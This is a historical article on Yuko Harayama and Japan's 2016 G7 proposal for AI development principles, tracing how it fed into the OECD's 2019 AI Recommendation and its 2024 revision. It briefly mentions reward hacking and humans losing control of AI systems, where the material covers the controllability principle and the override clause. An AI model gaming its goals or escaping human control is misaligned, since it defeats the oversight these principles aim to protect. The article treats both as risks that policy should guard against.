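# Yuko Harayama and Japan's push for international AI principles through the G7 and OECD

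## Japan's 2016 proposal to the G7

Yuko Harayama is a Japanese science-policy scholar and official who has worked since 2016 on what governments should expect of the people who develop and use artificial intelligence. In April 2016 Japan asked the G7, a group of seven large democracies, to lead talks on principles for AI development. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the OECD Recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Several Japanese ministries and offices contributed between those dates, and their roles are easy to confuse.

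The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also attends. It has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power to make law. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it largely sets the agenda. Leaders hold a summit, ministers meet on their own subjects, and the texts they issue commit governments politically but not legally.

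The OECD, a Paris-based organization of mostly rich democracies, has the staff and standing committees that the G7 lacks. It issues studies and non-binding standards on digital matters. In 2016 Japan had in mind the precedent of the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which lawmakers in many countries drew on when they wrote data-protection laws, even though the guidelines carried no penalty.

Non-binding principles are agreed standards of conduct that carry political weight but no legal penalty. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the Communications ministry), which oversees telecommunications and represented Japan in OECD digital policy, had practical reasons to prefer them. In *How to foster the sound development of AI*, a ministry presentation to a United Nations forum, Tsuchiya (2018) said that countries needed to talk to each other because AI services would cross borders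 over networks. When the Communications ministry answered comments on a later set of principles for AI use, it added that AI was in its infancy and that legislation at that stage could discourage both development and use.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications was one of several Japanese bodies dealing with AI in spring 2016. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a Cabinet Office body chaired by the prime minister, advises on science strategy for the whole government. The ministry's *報告書2016 ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), a report on the impacts and risks of AI networking, lists the others. On 12 April Prime Minister Shinzo Abe ordered a road map for AI research and its industrial use, and six days later three ministries set up a strategy council to write it. The Cabinet Office's own advisory board on AI and society, which Harayama chaired, first met on 30 May.

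Harayama, a former professor at Tohoku University, was deputy director of the OECD's directorate for science, technology and industry from 2010 to 2012. In 2013 she became an executive member of Japan's science council, a senior government post she still held in 2016. The council was separate from the ministry that took the proposal to the G7.

### From an expert panel to Takamatsu

The proposal grew out of a panel that the Communications ministry's research institute convened in February 2016. The panel had 37 members by the ministry's count, from engineering, computer science, law, economics and philosophy, and Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo chaired it. It studied "AI networking", the ministry's term for AI systems that connect to the internet and to one another, which is why the English texts refer to "AI to be networked". On 15 April the panel published an interim report, which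 recommended drafting principles for AI research and development modeled on the OECD's privacy and security guidelines.

Newspapers reported the plan immediately, but not all described it as voluntary. According to The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), Japan wanted international rules with which AI developers "will have to comply", including a requirement that people be able to stop AI in an emergency. The Japan Times reported a milder version, in which the minister would present eight principles and call for deeper discussion with the OECD and other organisations. Both mentioned the recent victory of Google's program AlphaGo over a Go champion and the government's estimate that AI would be worth about 121 trillion yen to the Japanese economy around 2045.

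The G7's ministers for information and communication technology met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April, their first meeting in this format in 21 years. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese minister, chaired the meeting and made the proposal. The Japan Times (2016) reported that she told journalists after the first day that she had introduced the eight principles and found general support for further discussion.

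Her delegation also handed out a single sheet in English, the *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It refers to the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security and concludes that "it is necessary to begin discussions and considerations toward formulating an international guideline", which developers would take into account in their work. The eight principles are given below in the ministry's wording, with some of the detail that the panel's full report added in June.

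1. Transparency: developers should ensure "the abilities to explain and verify the behaviors" of a system. The panel wanted records of what a system had done and wanted developers to avoid black-box algorithms.
2. User assistance: systems should "assist users and appropriately provide users with opportunities to make choices". This took in default settings, nudges and design for disabled people.
3. Controllability: "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". Here the panel drew on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, and listed emergency stops, limits on a system's access to networks, and the design of its goals and reward functions.
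4. Security: "Ensuring the robustness and dependability of the AI network system", against physical attack and jammed sensors as well as hacking.
5. Safety: the system should not "cause danger to the lives/bodies" of the people who use it or of anyone else.
6. Privacy: it "will not infringe the privacy of users and third parties". The panel counted robots entering the home and the collection of brain data as privacy questions.
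7. Ethics: "Respecting human dignity and individuals' autonomy" in research and development.
8. Accountability: "Accomplishing accountability to related stakeholders such as users", which for the panel meant that developers explain their work, disclose information and talk to the people affected.

Developers are to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security, but the sheet calls only for "giving consideration" to user assistance, safety and privacy. That wording is weak for a safety rule about not endangering lives, and it suggests a discussion draft more than a finished code.

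On controllability, one of the eight principles, the panel had first expected loss of control only at a late stage, when people and networked AI would live side by side. It changed its mind after working through scenarios about robots. Someone could hijack a robot's firmware, or a self-driving car's automation could fail when the driver was out of practice. The Communications ministry's June report concluded that small, local losses of control could come much sooner, and that one failure could spread through the network to other machines.

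### What the other ministers agreed to

Takaichi had asked the G7 to lead an international discussion, with the OECD's help, that would work towards a set of development principles. The main text of the ministers' joint declaration (G7, 2016) does not commit to such a discussion or mention principles or a guideline. It mentions AI in one of its 34 paragraphs, in a list with the Internet of Things, big data, 5G and robotics. In that paragraph, the ministers promised to encourage research and to design policies that "take into account the broader societal and economic implications" of such technologies.

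The principles appear in a weaker form in an annex, where the G7 (2016) recorded that Japan, Germany and Italy would welcome joint study of networked AI to "discuss and share information on possible principles in development of networked AI". The annex lists projects that members could choose to join, including a French start-up programme and the EU's research on the human brain. Canada, France, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU did not sign up to the AI item.

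At the closing press conference, Takaichi said that the G7 should lead the effort to develop principles, working with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. The transcript is the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016). None of the other seven delegations mentioned AI in its opening remarks, which covered data flows, cybersecurity and the goal of bringing another 1.5 billion people online. This did not necessarily mean that they opposed Japan's proposal. When a Japanese reporter asked the British minister, Ed Vaizey, about the eight principles, he praised Japan's "very sensible approach" and offered to help refine them.

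Japanese accounts written afterwards describe more support for the proposal than the G7's own texts do. The panel's June report states that the other countries gave their assent, and Tsuchiya's slides say they agreed to the proposal. They probably did agree to keep talking, which is also what Takaichi had reported after the first day, but these accounts are not enough to show that they approved the eight principles. The ministry was careful to distinguish agreements from proposals in its press release that day, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), in which ministers "agreed" to promote the Internet of Things, while on AI "Japan proposed" an analysis that would lead to a discussion of principles. A year later, in its *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*, the ministry wrote that "Japan and some G7 members" planned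 to pursue the principles through the OECD.

The 2018 slides also describe the proposed guideline as "non-regulatory and non-binding". The 2016 sheet implies this by taking the OECD guidelines as its model, but it does not use those words. The ministry had good reason to be explicit after the press reports about compulsory rules and a year of complaints from developers.

Takaichi made the proposal, and her ministry and Sudo's panel prepared it. She has since become prime minister, and according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), she told the G7 summit in June 2026 that Japan had led international discussions. Harayama's name does not appear in the sheet, the declaration, the annex, the press release or the press-conference transcript. Her advisory board cannot have shaped the proposal, since it first met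 a month after the Takamatsu meeting. She may have talked with colleagues in the ministry beforehand, but no document from the meeting shows it.

### The draft guidelines and their critics

In October 2016 the ministry turned the panel into a larger standing conference, still under Sudo, and asked it to expand the eight brief principles into a guideline that other countries could discuss. The ministry's call for comments (2016) ran from 28 December to 31 January 2017, and a second round followed on the draft report. In July 2017 the conference published its draft guidelines "for international discussions", which kept the eight principles and added a ninth, collaboration, on making AI systems work together.

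Many of the comments expressed a fear that the guidelines would discourage people from building AI. The ministry summarised the comments without names and answered them one by one in *整理した論点に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, its table of replies to the first round. Some critics said that a guideline with no definition of AI would leave software developers unsure whether it covered them. Others objected that the maker of a single piece of AI software cannot guarantee the safety or controllability of the whole system in which someone else installs it. The ministry conceded both points. It defined AI software as software that changes its own output or program in use by learning from data, and it applied the principles to whole systems. It also exempted development in closed settings, such as laboratories and secure sandboxes.

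The ministry had suggested that an independent body might certify AI systems against the principles, using information that developers volunteered. A commenter warned that this would inhibit developers and hold back the technology. The ministry deleted the passage, saying it did not want anyone to think it was planning compulsory certification.

The ministry kept general-purpose AI, meaning systems able to handle a wide range of tasks, within the scope of its guidelines. *報告書２０１７（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*, the replies to the second round of comments, records the complaint that such systems were a remote prospect and that covering them could restrict the freedom of research. The ministry answered that experts disagreed about the timing, that the line between specialised and general AI was hard to draw, and that the guidelines were not binding. It refused to write an exemption but added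 a sentence promising further discussion of the definition. Given the systems now in daily use, the ministry judged this better than its critics did. The same replies mention a footnote on reward hacking, in which a system formally reaches the goal it was given by doing something its developers never intended.

One commenter doubted that people could always stop an AI system safely, and so thought the controllability principle unrealistic. The ministry replied that the principles were guidance and set no standard that developers had to meet. It said developers should do what their technology allowed and explain what they could not do, including the limits of their control. This reply answers the fear of regulation well, but it also weakens the principle considerably, because on this reading a developer who cannot control a system can satisfy the principle by saying so.

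Not all critics wanted lighter rules. One asked for a ban on arming AI and on letting it copy itself. Another, commenting on the later principles for AI use, argued that improvised soft law was itself bad for investment because it was unpredictable, and that the government should pass a statute if it meant to regulate.

In a position paper that cites the draft guidelines, the Tokyo machine-learning company Preferred Networks (2018) objected that people were using the word "AI" for several technologies with different risks and benefits. It argued that principles written for one of these technologies and applied to another could destroy benefits or miss real dangers. The company wanted discussion of machine-learning systems left to specialists who understood the statistics. The ministry's broad definition is open to this criticism, although a narrower one might have become outdated.

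### Turin, September 2017

Italy held the G7 presidency in 2017, and its ministers' meeting in Turin produced a separate annex on "human-centric AI", meaning AI judged by what it does for people and society. In the annex, dated 26 September, the G7 (2017) credited Japan with starting the discussion, writing that countries had held events to exchange views, "building on the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu". The only example it gives is the Communications ministry's work on the guidelines.

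This was an advance on 2016, since AI now had its own annex in the name of the whole G7, whereas only three members had backed the earlier item. Japan got less on substance, because the ministers did not adopt the draft guidelines or any other principles. The annex lists accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety, all recognisable from the Takamatsu sheet, alongside growth and jobs as topics under discussion. The ministers promised more dialogue, "supported by the OECD". The OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy had already planned work for 2017 and 2018 on the benefits and policy problems of digitalisation, including AI.

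## Harayama's advisory board and her case for working through the OECD

While the Communications ministry was drafting principles for people who build AI, the Cabinet Office's Advisory Board on AI and Human Society considered more broadly how AI would affect work, law, schooling and daily life, and who should deal with those effects. The board had twelve members, including Harayama, and met six times, the last on 20 January 2017. Harayama recruited at least some of the members herself. At the last meeting, the mathematician Noriko Arai recalled a Sunday phone call from Harayama that lasted about an hour, and said she had doubted that such a discussion would be possible.

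The board's mandate came from a five-year science plan that the cabinet adopted in January 2016. The plan introduced Society 5.0, the government's name for the society that would follow the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. Cabinet Office slides on the board's background define it as a "human-centred" society that joins digital and physical systems to bring goods and services to people of any age, sex, region or language. This aim was already government policy when the board first met. Under the plan, the state also had to bring different groups together to discuss the ethical and legal problems of new technology. That passage, quoted in a second set of Cabinet Office slides, names AI alongside genetic diagnosis and regenerative medicine.

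### From cases to common issues

Yutaka Matsuo, a deep-learning researcher at the University of Tokyo, said in October 2016 that talk about AI and society easily turns vague because anyone can comment on it. To avoid this, the board started from particular uses of AI in transport, manufacturing, personal services and conversation. All four fields were familiar to the public, and Japanese industry was strong in them. For each field, the secretariat outlined a near-future scenario and listed what might go wrong.

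The board then sorted the problems into six kinds. Ethics, law and society came from genome research, where scholars had long studied the three together. The board added the economy because of jobs and industry, education because of the children who would grow up with AI, and research so that it would have some advice for developers. The Cabinet Office's minutes of 18 October 2016 describe the resulting matrix, with a row for each kind of issue and a column for each field. Staff read along each row, drew frames of the same colour around similar problems, and wrote the shared problem in a last column. Harayama wanted readers to be able to trace any general statement back to the cases behind it.

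In *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, her slides for a talk in London, Harayama (2016) asked who would be responsible if a self-driving car hit someone: "Auto company? AI developer? Data supplier?" That question belongs where the transport column crosses the law row, but her list of common legal issues broadens it to how to establish responsibility for any accident caused by AI. The board answered that lawmakers should settle who is responsible for what as each technology matures, and that insurance should cover the rare accidents nobody can predict. Otherwise, companies unsure of their liability would hold back. At Arai's prompting, the board added that not using AI also carries risks, which would matter a lot if automated cars turned out to kill fewer people than human drivers do.

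The matrix can also be read down its columns. Shoko Suzuki, another member, thought this was its real value, because a column gives a picture of a whole way of life. Under ethics, the car may have to choose between its driver and a pedestrian, a case that appears in the Cabinet Office's digest of members' remarks. Under research, liability law needs transparent software, because nobody can assign blame without finding out how the system reached its decision. Under education, Arisa Ema, who studies science and society, had heard of driving schools where buyers of automated cars could learn to use them.

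Arai did not think that insurance settled the matter. She said automated cars might save many lives statistically and still kill a few people in bizarre ways, and those victims, unlike patients who try a new treatment, would never have accepted the risk. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 20 January 2017, she added that makers could not always know what their cars had learned, and that paying for a death was a different question from whether it was right to build the car. Shinya Ouchi, a labour lawyer, complained that the draft did not distinguish private from compulsory insurance, or civil from criminal liability. Harayama admitted that the draft was vague here and promised to rework it, but she doubted that the technical question had a clear answer. Arai's objection is a good one, because insurance can settle who pays while leaving open whether anyone did wrong. The final report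 kept the recommendation on insurance but raised, under a separate heading, the possibility of rethinking basic legal concepts.

Kazuo Hashimoto, an engineer who had built AI systems for decades, noticed in October that the matrix's research row was empty. The secretariat conceded that the board had discussed problems for users but not what happens in laboratories. The board relied on work the Communications ministry had already done for that row.

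### The report of March 2017

The board published its report on 24 March 2017. The draft text took an hour or two to read and had more than 120 pages of appendices. The board concluded that Japan should guide AI's development rather than slow it, and address people's worries so that the country could get the most out of the technology.

The members expected tasks to change more than jobs to vanish. In the meantime, they feared unemployment in some occupations and labour shortages in others. Workers would need the skills to move, and the state would have to provide the training. Ouchi wanted employment and education policy explicitly linked, and both appear in one heading of the final report. Schools were to base their curriculum on evidence of what AI does badly, which the draft listed as understanding meaning deeply and communicating in joint work. The advice to keep checking the evidence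 has held up better than that list, which is now dated.

The ethical findings are mostly warnings. AI systems might change people's feelings, beliefs and behaviour, or rank people, without their knowledge. Matsuo and Hashimoto pointed out that advertising already did this. The board preferred to handle works made with AI through contracts and guidelines rather than by extending exclusive rights such as copyright.

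The Cabinet Office's final report lists the ministry's eight principles in a footnote to the chapter on research, and the board did not draft a competing set. In October the secretariat said it had written the chapter to link up with the ministry's principles, and the January draft told researchers to follow guidelines of the kind the ministry was preparing. Harayama's London slides keep six of the eight principles, leave out user assistance and safety, and add "visibility". The addition probably reflects Arai's point in October that most AI reaches people inside some other product or service, so they cannot tell whether they are dealing with it.

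The report includes a box on whether AI will surpass humans. When the secretariat explained the draft, it said experts thought superintelligence was very unlikely to come from existing methods such as machine learning and did not expect it for several decades. That forecast now looks far too confident. The box also included the more careful position that other groups could reasonably plan for the worst case, however improbable it seemed.

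Masazumi Wakatabe, an economist, asked twice for policy recommendations but did not get them. Harayama replied that the ministries were at different stages and that the board could hardly instruct them but could warn them that their policies depended on each other. Fumio Shimpo, a law professor, wanted the report clearly labeled as the start of a discussion so that nobody would mistake it for a finished inquiry.

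The public had some input. The board ran an online questionnaire, and by January Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, had held 33 workshops with about 150 visitors, using scenarios from the board's four fields. Hopes and fears were about evenly balanced. One visitor thought it would be sad to come home and find a self-driving car waiting in place of a parent.

### What Harayama meant by human-centred

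One of Harayama's London slides shows an arrow from "Technology-driven" to "Human-centered". In her presentation, innovation policymakers should start with the society people want and then ask what science can do for it. She took a lesson from each earlier society: sustainability from hunting and gathering, inclusiveness from farming, efficiency from industry, and the power of intellect from the information age. Society 5.0 was to combine these lessons and have "Everybody on board".

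Harayama told the board in October that people seldom discussed what kind of society they were aiming for, even apart from AI, and lived as if the answer were given, but that AI had forced them to face the question. In *「Society 5.0」にみる我が国の未来社会像*, slides for a talk on Japan's future society, Harayama (2017) described social values as something people had once received and now had to rebuild.

She also wanted people to be free to refuse AI. The secretariat credited her with the idea that people who accepted an AI service and later changed their minds should be able to have their data erased, and her London slides link the freedom "to use" or "not to use" AI with the right to be forgotten. Shimpo reminded the board in January that Japanese law contained no right to be forgotten. Arai's point about hidden AI is a harder problem, because patients who don't know that AI contributed to a diagnosis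 cannot refuse it. Harayama agreed that people first had to be able to see where AI was being used, and she wanted the report to alert them to it.

Being human-centred also meant not leaving the decision to experts. Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist, asked whether the report treated AI's progress as something that happens to society or something society can direct. Matsuo wanted it to say that society can direct it. Harayama answered that the board had assumed research would go on and had asked what might follow. A few minutes later she said that nobody should leave the subject to specialists, since everyone had an active part in it. Her two replies are hard to reconcile, because if research simply goes on, the public has a say in how to live with AI but little say in what gets built.

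### The argument for the OECD

Harayama made her case for working internationally in several remarks at the October meeting. The United States, European countries and others were holding debates like Japan's, and when she compared them, she found that the issues were converging, which made a common discussion possible. She also argued that other countries' decisions would affect Japan, so it was better to help those debates go well than to wait for the results.

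Harayama argued for working through the OECD. Governments ran their own inquiries, she said, but then cited the OECD's reports. The timing was also good, because the OECD's next two-year budget cycle would begin in 2017, with digitalisation as a key theme for the whole organisation and AI prominent within it. Her old directorate, science, technology and innovation, would lead the work, starting with a forum in November. She wanted Japan to influence the direction of the work if it could, rather than just watch, and that required being properly involved from the start.

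Her years at the OECD probably explain how well she knew its budget cycle. Her claim about citations is the weak step in her argument because the minutes give no example, although the 1980 privacy guidelines would have been one. Her aim also differed a little from the ministry's. The ministry wanted an agreed guideline for developers, while Harayama spoke of influencing OECD reports and, in these minutes, did not ask for a set of international principles. The board's draft report came closer to asking for one in January, when it called for work on which values the world should share.

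Matsuo doubted that a country could shape rules without industrial strength. He said Japan could no longer hold a meaningful debate about how search engines should work because it had lost that industry and become merely a user. Arai countered that Europe had no Google either, but had found a point where the technology was weak and compliance expensive, and had objected there by asserting a right to be forgotten. She thought industrial competitiveness belonged in a different report.

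Harayama said that the two were not really opposed. Because information behaves partly like a public good, she thought the ordinary picture of economic competition did not fit. She saw the board's job as pointing out what was new. Whether Japanese companies then profited was a separate matter, though she would be glad if they did. This avoided a dispute but did not answer Matsuo. His doubt applies directly to her own plan, because if only countries with strong AI companies get a hearing, good arguments at the OECD will not achieve much. Arai's example is some evidence that good arguments can, although the European Union has a far larger market to bargain with than Japan. Matsuo did get part of what he wanted, since the draft's economic chapter ended with a call to speed up Japan's AI policy for the sake of competitiveness.

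Ema raised a different objection, that other countries were discussing dual use, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications, and the board was not. She had brought it up before, but the secretariat had referred to it only indirectly, as developments that economic logic would not drive. She argued that Japan had to say what it thought if it wanted to join international discussions, and that not discussing the matter at all was the worst course. Harayama replied that she had found little of substance on it in foreign documents, though the people she talked to abroad took it seriously. She said it was a delicate subject that mixed gatherings of experts rarely put on the agenda. In January she acknowledged that Ema had raised it from the outset and that the board had failed to cover it. She offered to consider saying so in the report, but none of the final report's headings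 mentions military use.

### Kyoto, London and Paris

Harayama was presenting the board's work to foreign governments before the board had a report. On 2 October 2016 she gave a 25-minute keynote in Kyoto at a lunch for science ministers. About 23 countries attended the day's meetings, and the programme allowed no questions after her talk. According to the Cabinet Office's record of these contacts, guests photographed her slides and asked for copies, which shows only some curiosity. In early January her office sent an English version of the matrix to the embassies in Tokyo.

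On 29 November she spoke at a meeting of British and Japanese officials and scientists at the Royal Society in London. The British side supported involving the public but warned that people's reactions to a new technology are hard to predict. The two countries agreed that it was important to keep exchanging information about the ethics of AI.

The Paris meeting on 17 November mattered most for what came later. It was the Technology Foresight Forum, which the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy holds every two years on a new technology. The committee's members chose AI as the theme, with what OECD (2016) calls "strong support" from Japan's Communications ministry. A ministry official told Harayama's board in October that the ministry was co-hosting the forum and paying for it through a special contribution. Harayama acknowledged that the ministry was in the lead and was Japan's point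 of contact with the committee, and she hoped her board could take part alongside it.

She spoke by video from Tokyo. According to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), she described the board and its human-centred aim, went through the six kinds of issue, and called for a social dialogue about them. She also mentioned "off switches", which the summary describes as a way for people not to use AI, whereas the ministry's emergency stop was a safeguard against machines out of control. She said governments had to set limits on automated decisions. The summary does not record her asking the OECD for principles or a guideline.

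Susumu Hirano, a Chuo University professor who had been deputy chair of the ministry's expert panel, made that case and presented its eight principles. He applied them to the example of a driverless car on a bridge that must either protect its occupants or minimize deaths. In his report to the ministry, *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*, Hirano (2016) wrote that people had to stand at the back of a room that usually has empty seats, and that the mood largely favoured the principles, especially transparency, ethics and controllability. He was judging the reception of his own talk, but the OECD's summary partly supports his account. It lists transparency among the day's strongest themes and records that several participants encouraged the OECD to develop general guidelines.

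Speakers also proposed alternatives to Japan's list. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath recommended a British set of principles for robotics, under which robots are ordinary products that somebody must own and answer for. Microsoft's speaker presented six principles from the company's chief executive. Some participants thought governments might have to ban autonomous weapons, and one speaker wanted governments to bring defence companies together to discuss the ethics of killer robots. A month earlier, Harayama had told Ema that such meetings seldom took up the subject.

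Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's division on digital economy policy, closed the forum. She saw a consensus on the need for "human-centric AI". Harayama had argued for this, but several other speakers had also talked about AI that serves people, so the phrase cannot be credited to her alone. Carblanc then set out a timetable of analysis in 2017, a wider discussion that September and, if the committee's members agreed, guidance or a draft Recommendation during 2018. According to Hirano, this plan started from Japan's proposal, but the OECD describes it as building on work in Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom, and on private initiatives.

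## The OECD expert group and the 2019 Recommendation

The OECD followed the timetable that Carblanc had set out in Paris, but finished several months late. The wider discussion planned for September 2017 became a conference, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", which the OECD held with the Communications ministry in Paris on 26 and 27 October, according to Tsuchiya's slides. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence*, an article written shortly before the conference, treated the G7 ministers' promise of further dialogue in Turin as a mandate.

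The OECD's conference summary, *AI: Intelligent machines, smart policies*, reports broad agreement that AI needed national and international policy frameworks. Speakers wanted governments to help companies adopt AI and to set safeguards. Their main concerns were transparency and oversight, algorithmic discrimination, and privacy abuses, followed by newer questions about liability and safety.

In December the ministry and the OECD held a session under the same title in Geneva, at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. Porciuncula and Yokomori (2017) proposed the session in *IGF 2017 WS #93 AI*. Yokomori was a ministry official on secondment to the OECD, so Japan had staff inside the organisation as well as delegates on its committees. Karine Perset, an OECD economist, told the audience that the OECD had started its dialogue on AI under Japan's leadership and might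 work on a high-level, non-binding framework (Saez, 2018, *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*).

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy decided to set up a group of experts to work out which principles might encourage people to trust and use AI. The committee had a draft Recommendation in mind for 2019, but the outcome was still open that autumn. *OECD Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Perset and Nishigata, 2018), a set of slides for a network of parliamentarians dated 10 October, has a question mark after "OECD Council Recommendation on AI".

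### Who sat on the expert group

The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018. National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated members, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a notice from TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD. The OECD also invited some experts.

The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group. Thirty-three came through governments or the European Commission, nine through the advisory committees for business, unions, civil society and the technical community, and thirteen by invitation, including people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and UNESCO. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had members in the group although they did not belong to the OECD. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the group. He also chaired the digital committee and had moderated the session in Geneva.

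Japan's two members were Osamu Sudo, whose name the OECD spelled "Sudoh", and Susumu Hirano. They had been chair and deputy chair of the ministry's 2016 panel. Kentaro Kotsuki, who directed policy research at the ministry's institute for communications policy, is listed as a contributor. Harayama is not listed as a member or among the seventeen other people the OECD thanked. She may have discussed the work with Sudo or Hirano, but that is a guess.

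Two subgroups worked on definitions. A Mexican telecoms regulator and a Slovenian AI researcher moderated the one on what an AI system is. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French institute INRIA moderated the one on the system's "lifecycle". The 2019 version divided the lifecycle into four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring.

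The lifecycle lets a standard assign duties to different people at different times. Japanese developers had complained that the maker of one piece of software could not guarantee the safety of a whole system. The OECD responded by defining "AI actors" as everyone with an active part in the lifecycle, including organisations that only operate a system, and asking each to act according to its role. This is better than the ministry's approach, which had applied the principles to whole systems without saying as clearly who should do what.

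The group met four times. MIT hosted one meeting and the Emirates' AI ministry another, and the World Governments Summit's *AIGO expert group meeting in partnership with OECD* describes the session at that summit as the last. (AIGO was the group's abbreviation, which a permanent OECD working party has used since 2022.)

### From the experts to the ministers

The expert group was informal, and its job was to scope principles, a more modest task than negotiating them. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describe this as "foundational work in developing a scoping proposal". The group handed over a final document in early 2019, and governments took over through the digital committee, where the Communications ministry represented Japan. The committee drew on the experts' document to develop a draft, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and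 15 March. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives these steps but not who proposed which words. Sudo and Hirano could therefore influence the document that governments drew on, and Japan's officials had another chance to influence the text in the committee.

The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries signed up, including all 36 OECD members at the time and six non-members, which AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. In June, three years after Takamatsu, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, met in Osaka under Japan's presidency and welcomed G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation.

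### Five principles and five recommendations

The first half of the Recommendation is for everyone with a stake in AI, and above all for the people who build and run it. The OECD's 2019 principles were:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, dignity, non-discrimination and labour rights.
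3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with AI, including at work, and be able to understand a result and challenge one that harms them.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should function properly even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should be able to trace data and decisions, and should manage risks in every phase of the lifecycle.
5. Accountability. AI actors answer for the proper working of their systems and for respecting the other principles, depending on their role and on what is technically possible.

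The second half recommends that governments invest in research and open datasets, and foster the infrastructure and data-sharing that AI needs. Governments should adapt their rules where necessary and let developers test systems in controlled settings. They should train people and support workers displaced by AI. They should also cooperate across borders, including on technical standards and ways to measure AI.

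Matched by subject, these ten items line up with the two earlier Japanese lists as follows.

| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Japan's eight principles, 2016 | Advisory board's six kinds of issue |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | None | Society, economy |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Ethics, privacy, a little of controllability | Ethics, law |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency, part of user assistance | Ethics, research |
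| Robustness, security and safety | Security, safety | Research |
| Accountability | Accountability | Law |
| Investing in research | None | Research |
| Digital ecosystem | None | None |
| Enabling policy environment | None | Law |
| Skills and the labour market | None | Education, economy |
| International cooperation | None | None |

The ministry's list was for developers, so it overlaps only with the first half of the Recommendation. Harayama's board had looked at schools, jobs and the law, and these subjects recur in the second half, which is for governments. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the OECD has departments for employment and education and would very likely have covered those subjects anyway. Fairness has no counterpart among the ministry's eight headings, although by 2017 the ministry was studying bias in automated decisions.

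### Human control, from 2016 to 2024

The ministry's controllability principle was about keeping machines under control, through emergency stops and other means. The 2019 Recommendation reduced human control to a single example in its principle on human-centred values, under which AI actors were to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination".

The phrase is vague, but its place in the text suggests that it protects people's rights by letting a person decide. It fits a bank's automated loan refusal better than a robot that nobody can switch off. The safety principle did not mention an emergency stop, though one would belong there. The closest mention was in the definition of the lifecycle, which said that the decision to retire a system could come at any point while it was operating.

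Other groups were also asking for human control. The trade unions wanted "human-in-command requirements" and a right to an explanation. The Internet Governance Forum's session report *AI* (2017) records a discussion in Geneva about how to keep making free choices in a world full of AI. This resembles Harayama's wish in 2016 that people should be able to refuse AI, and the 2019 phrase is arguably closer to her idea than to the ministry's. But several groups were making similar points, so the resemblance does not show where the wording came from.

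The OECD revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024 and brought back the idea of human control over machines. The safety principle now calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The revision also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and explicitly mentioned misuse. In the report that prepared the revision, the OECD (2024) said it included the override clause because governments at a November 2023 summit in Britain had discussed the risk of humans losing control of AI.

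The OECD took eight years to adopt something like the emergency stop on the Japanese panel's list, and it credited the British summit. The panel deserves credit for seeing the problem early. The new clause has the same weakness as the ministry's version, since it applies only "as appropriate" and does not specify who decides when a system must be stopped.

### Japan's Social Principles

While the expert group was meeting, Japan was also writing its own AI principles. A Cabinet Office council chaired by Sudo produced the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. The OECD's *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), an entry in its policy database, lists them as non-binding and still active. They aim for an "AI-Ready Society", one that has changed its schools, laws and industries enough to use AI well.

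According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the council discussed an early draft on 2 October 2018, a week after the experts first met in Paris. The deputy chair, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory, said that nearly all existing principles were for developers. He wanted a separate set for society, covering what governments should do about law, retraining and people's dependence on AI, and thought no other country had yet published a system that combined the two. The members liked the idea, and Koichi Hori, an engineer, asked for arrows in both directions between the two sets, so that each could be used to correct the other.

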